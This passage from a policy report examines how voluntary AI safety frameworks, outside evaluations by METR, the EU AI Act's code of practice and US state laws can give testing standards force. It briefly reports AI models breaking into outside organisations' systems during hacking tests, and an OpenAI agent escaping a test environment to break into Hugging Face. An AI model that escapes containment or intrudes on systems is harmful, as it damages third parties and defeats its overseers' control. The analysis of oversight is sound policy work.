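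METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on different evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few participants and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

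Companies can also be wrong about their own conduct. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. It found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside review therefore helped correct the public account before METR had read the evidence.

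Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with office space and company hardware. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis.

Anthropic could still remove confidential details, and in November it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could disclose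 that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Pistillo cites British government advice that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has reached them. Even with more access, METR could not settle that question for Anthropic's July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

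Pistillo proposes breaking each dangerous ability into smaller skills that a model would need first. Developers could agree on a list of these skills through the Frontier Model Forum, and formal standards bodies could refine it later. Testers might agree more easily on whether a model has one of these skills than on whether it offers "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase Pistillo quotes from OpenAI's policy. Someone would still have to decide which skills should trigger a response.

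The definition of accountability that Rost uses requires that others can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that this body can impose consequences. METR can now observe a good deal at Anthropic and publish its disagreements, but it cannot penalise the company or make it stay in the arrangement.

### Practices that spread without compulsion

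Voluntary practice has still changed a great deal since 2023. Anthropic published its policy that year, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024, and by 2025 researchers could compare the frameworks of twelve developers. Outside scrutiny has also spread. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

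Companies also publish information that makes them look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several examples from the August report. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

It is harder to show that the commitments caused any of this. The Seoul commitments came too late to explain the policies Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, but the deadline probably influenced later ones. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Pressure from customers or general publicity is unlikely to have produced such close timing. But the deadline may only have brought forward documents the companies would have written anyway. They could also see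 regulation coming, because a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asked developers to adopt a safety framework.

The deadline also did little to settle what a framework should contain. Pistillo notes that researchers have criticised the early frameworks as vague, too different to compare, and hard for outsiders to verify.

The White House scores also don't show what caused companies to act as they did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Forum membership also counted as evidence that a company shared information about risks, which helped it earn one of the 30 points.

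A fairer test would score companies before and after they signed, and score similar companies that never signed over the same period. If signatories rose from 40% to 60% while the others rose from 20% to 40%, the commitments would probably have made little difference, even though the signatories scored higher throughout. Wang and colleagues did not have such a comparison. They propose that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, and say what they would have done anyway.

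## How law, purchasing and audits give voluntary standards force

Nobody could fine a company for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. Standards bodies usually can't fine companies either, but governments, customers and courts can impose consequences for not meeting a standard. The Centre for International Law (2017) explains that, under trade law, an imported product that fails a mandatory technical regulation cannot be sold. A voluntary standard can acquire the same force without any change to its text.

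### Five ways a standard comes to bind

A voluntary standard gains force most directly when a law cites it. Many American states and cities adopted the fire-safety code that the steel conduit makers fought over, so builders there could not simply ignore it. That gave the steel makers a good reason to pack a private association's meeting with voters.

European product law often creates a presumption of compliance instead. The law on toys, for example, sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write detailed tests at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy meeting the standard satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but must show that it meets those requirements. If following the standard costs €20,000 and building a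 separate case costs €100,000, with some risk of rejection, nearly every manufacturer will follow the standard.

Courts can use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Following common practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee success. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt them. An AI developer that tested its model exactly as its rivals did might likewise lose a lawsuit if better tests were available and cheap. A published standard that included those tests would make it harder for the developer to argue that nobody knew of them.

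Buyers and insurers can require a standard by contract. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set security rules for handling card data, and a shop that breaks them risks extra charges or losing the ability to take cards. In the earlier example of two AI developers, each got 2.5 from using its own test and 2 from using its rival's. If customers who insist on the common test are worth more than 0.5 to a developer, it does better to adopt that test. A government could create this incentive by asking bidders for its contracts to report results under a named protocol. Insurers also have reason to care about the test's quality, because they pay when something goes wrong.

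Finally, auditors can certify that a company follows a standard. A certificate has little force unless a law, buyer or insurer requires one, but it saves those who rely on it from each checking the company themselves. Auditors need precisely worded standards. They can check whether a developer allowed ten attempts and reported the average, but not whether it used "appropriate" elicitation.

### How a sardine standard defeated a European rule

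In 2002 the World Trade Organization (WTO) relied on a voluntary food standard to rule against a European regulation. The 1989 regulation reserved the name "sardines" for products made from a fish species found in the Black Sea, Mediterranean and North Atlantic (Matsushita, 2003, *ＥＣの鰯の表示*). Products made from the other species in the dispute, found off the Pacific coast of Peru and Chile, could not use the name.

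The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body for food standards, had adopted a more generous rule in 1978. It also reserved the name "sardines" on its own for the European species, but let canners sell other species as "X sardines" if the name fitted the law and custom of the country of sale and did not mislead consumers. A Peruvian company could therefore have sold its fish as "Pacific sardines".

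No country had to follow the Codex standard. But the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, in force since 1995, requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru began its complaint in March 2001. The WTO's judges had to answer four questions, which the WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2002) covers in turn:

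1. Was the European rule a technical regulation? It was, because companies had to obey it.
2. Was the Codex text a relevant international standard? The EU objected that only a few countries had approved it, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*. The judges held that a recognised body's standard counts even if the body did not adopt it by consensus, as InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, reports.
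3. Had the EU based its rule on that standard? It had not, because its rule banned names that the standard allowed.
4. Would the standard have failed to achieve the EU's aims, such as protecting consumers from confusion? Peru had to prove that it would work, and the judges found that Peru had done so.

The EU changed its rule in 2003 to let canners sell other species as sardines if the label also gave the scientific name.

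The ruling gave Codex no new power. The standard gained its force from a treaty that came 17 years after it, so the people who wrote it could not have known how much it would matter. Teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2006) includes the questions of whether the ruling made Codex standards binding in practice and whether this might backfire. It could, because governments would have a reason to block standards that they would once have let through and ignored.

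A country could try the same argument with an AI standard, but the agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. Whether a standard counts as international also depends on who wrote it. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna, the Appellate Body rejected a standard from an organisation that countries could join only by invitation. A standard from ISO would probably qualify, but guidance from the ten-member Network might not.

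The sardines ruling also made a government relax its rule and did not require any canner to do more. If ISO adopted a weak method for testing AI, an exporting country could use it to challenge another country's stricter method. The exporting country would have to show that the weak method was good enough for the other country's aims, which would be difficult if that method often missed dangerous abilities.

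### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) reported that in November 2024 the EU was the only jurisdiction that required such evaluations, and that no standards existed to ensure their quality. They proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, how easily others can use the test).

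The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, requires the first three. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) lists them but gives no method for achieving them.

Internal validity means that a score reflects what the model did and not a fault in the set-up, such as the program that misread some of the model's answers in the Network's pilot test. External validity means that the result applies outside the test. A virology quiz has little external validity if people who can answer its questions still can't do the laboratory work. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets consistent results, but the code sets no threshold for consistency. A technical body could set one, for example by requiring two laboratories' results to agree within their combined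 uncertainty (an E of at most 1).

The code is stricter about elicitation. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the elicitation that likely attackers could manage. On hacking tasks, for example, a model's success rate can rise steeply with its token budget. If real attackers could use a larger budget than the developer used in its tests, the developer would struggle to claim that it had met the requirement. At present, however, each developer makes its own estimate of the budget attackers could use.

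Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It has to include all relevant results, how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the office can ask for more. With only five samples, a technical fault that affected 13% of attempts would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.87^5) of appearing at least once.

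Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators. Evaluation teams should get enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 working days for most methods and risks.

Each company still defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and promises not to proceed if it isn't. Two developers with identical results could therefore make opposite decisions while both following the code, although each would have to justify its decision to the AI Office.

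Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is meant to bring less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. An American court, for example, could treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

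Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. A harmonised standard would give developers a firmer presumption of compliance, but none yet exists for these models. The standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also fell behind schedule. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

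### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first requests for information covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

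The requests followed Anthropic's hacking incidents and a similar one at OpenAI. OpenAI's agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

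These cases may show how far the law applies to testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand a developer's results when a model goes on sale but would have little control over how the company ran the most dangerous tests beforehand. If the Commission wins, its decision could turn a general duty to manage risk into specific requirements for isolating test environments, which a technical body could then write down.

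The fines can be large enough to matter, reaching up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The risk of that fine would outweigh a $500 million gain from releasing a model early only if the company thought the maximum fine was more than 83% likely.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers that share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models and tell officials about serious incidents, but they don't prescribe a test.

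| Law | Does it fix a test method? | What it makes developers disclose | What a technical body could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | No, but the code sets quality requirements | A detailed report on each model, to the AI Office | Definitions of reproducible results and sufficient elicitation |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | A public framework and summaries of risk assessments | Protocols that frameworks could cite, and a common format for results |
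| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | The same, and a method for checking compliance |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Auditing standards for frontier AI |

California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as a response to a dilemma, since regulating too early can entrench ineffective policies and regulating too late leaves people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. But the law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Officials may learn of a breach only after an incident or from a whistleblower.

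New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement. The state dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its requirement that every large frontier developer hire an independent auditor each year, starting in January 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks, recommends improvements and assesses its internal controls (DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It chooses the redactions within legal limits, and state officials have no explicit right to see the full report.

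The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed it, requires auditors to have experience with technical experts in frontier safety and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but frontier safety has only newer texts such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. Three developers are planning a standards body that is also intended to set auditors' qualifications. Whoever writes the text that auditors come to treat as generally accepted could gain a good deal of influence without further legislation.

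The audit is also weak because it mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. If one developer promised ten attempts on every hacking task and ran eight, while another promised "suitable testing" and ran two, the auditor could fault only the first. Companies therefore have a reason to make vaguer promises. Auditors would have something firmer to check if a framework cited an outside protocol, and the bill requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. The bill also forbids materially false statements about following the framework, so a developer that falsely claimed to follow the Network's guide could be in violation. The developer could still drop the promise, as Anthropic did with parts of its policy, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

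Another clause in the bill gives official guidance a similar force. Illinois may designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the act on incident reports and audits. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document counts as complying with the act to the extent that it meets the document's requirements, and violates the act if it fails to meet them. Guidance that is otherwise voluntary would therefore bind that developer until it withdrew.

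State fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. Illinois can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only its attorney general can bring a case (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a company's yearly revenue. Bad publicity or a lost customer could easily cost more. DLA Piper says it is not yet clear whether the public audit reports will affect companies that sell or buy tools built on the audited models.

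Other governments are considering audits too. A discussion draft in the US Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit developers, and Virginia has told officials to study a similar idea.

### Calls for mandatory testing

In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked for more than disclosure. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore.

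The statement asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

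The statement does not specify who would make the testing mandatory, since it addresses that request to companies. For an institution to meet when models crossed a threshold, countries would also need to agree on the threshold and how to measure it, and no technical body has settled either. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, had not signed, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India.

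On 9 November, nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluation and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. The declaration names the Network as a body that could help make results comparable. Google and Meta did not sign it, and it sets no deadlines or penalties. However, it promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the companies that signed would find it awkward to ignore the Network's guide if an authority recognised it.

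### The costs of making a standard binding

When a law cites a standard, a private committee decides part of what the public must obey. Voters cannot remove the committee's members, and companies can often afford to send more experts than charities or universities can. People may also have to pay to read the standard, as they do for ISO's specification on AI testing. In a 2024 ruling on toy safety standards, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them can override the standards bodies' commercial interests.

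If legislators cite one dated edition of a standard, later changes by the committee have no legal effect until legislators approve them. But AI tests age quickly, and a law that named one of the public hacking benchmarks that Armadin's agents passed would soon have required a useless test. Citing "the latest edition" keeps the law current but lets the committee change what the law requires. The EU's procedure for harmonised standards is a reasonable compromise, since officials can review each new edition before it creates a presumption of conformity. The review takes time, so the procedure suits rules about uncertainty, logs and elicitation better than lists of test questions.

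Numbers that legislators write into law themselves can also become outdated. The Illinois bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, developers could match a model just above the threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

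Legal force also gives companies more reason to fight over the text. Simcoe found longer delays at the IETF for documents that could become standards, even though those standards were voluntary. The removal of New York's audit clause suggests that companies may push harder when a text will bind them. Similarly, governments have agreed to capital standards with Basel's bank supervisors and then softened them in law.

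When a legal duty waits for a standard, a company that dislikes the duty may save money for as long as the committee is stuck. Unlike the firms in the war of attrition, it therefore has no reason to give way. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules could lead companies to expect that stalling a standard will delay the duty, whether or not anyone stalled these standards on purpose. A fallback that takes effect on a fixed date would remove this incentive. For example, the law could require developers to use a testing protocol chosen by a public institute if the committee has not agreed on one by then. Companies that wanted a different protocol would have to finish the standard in time.
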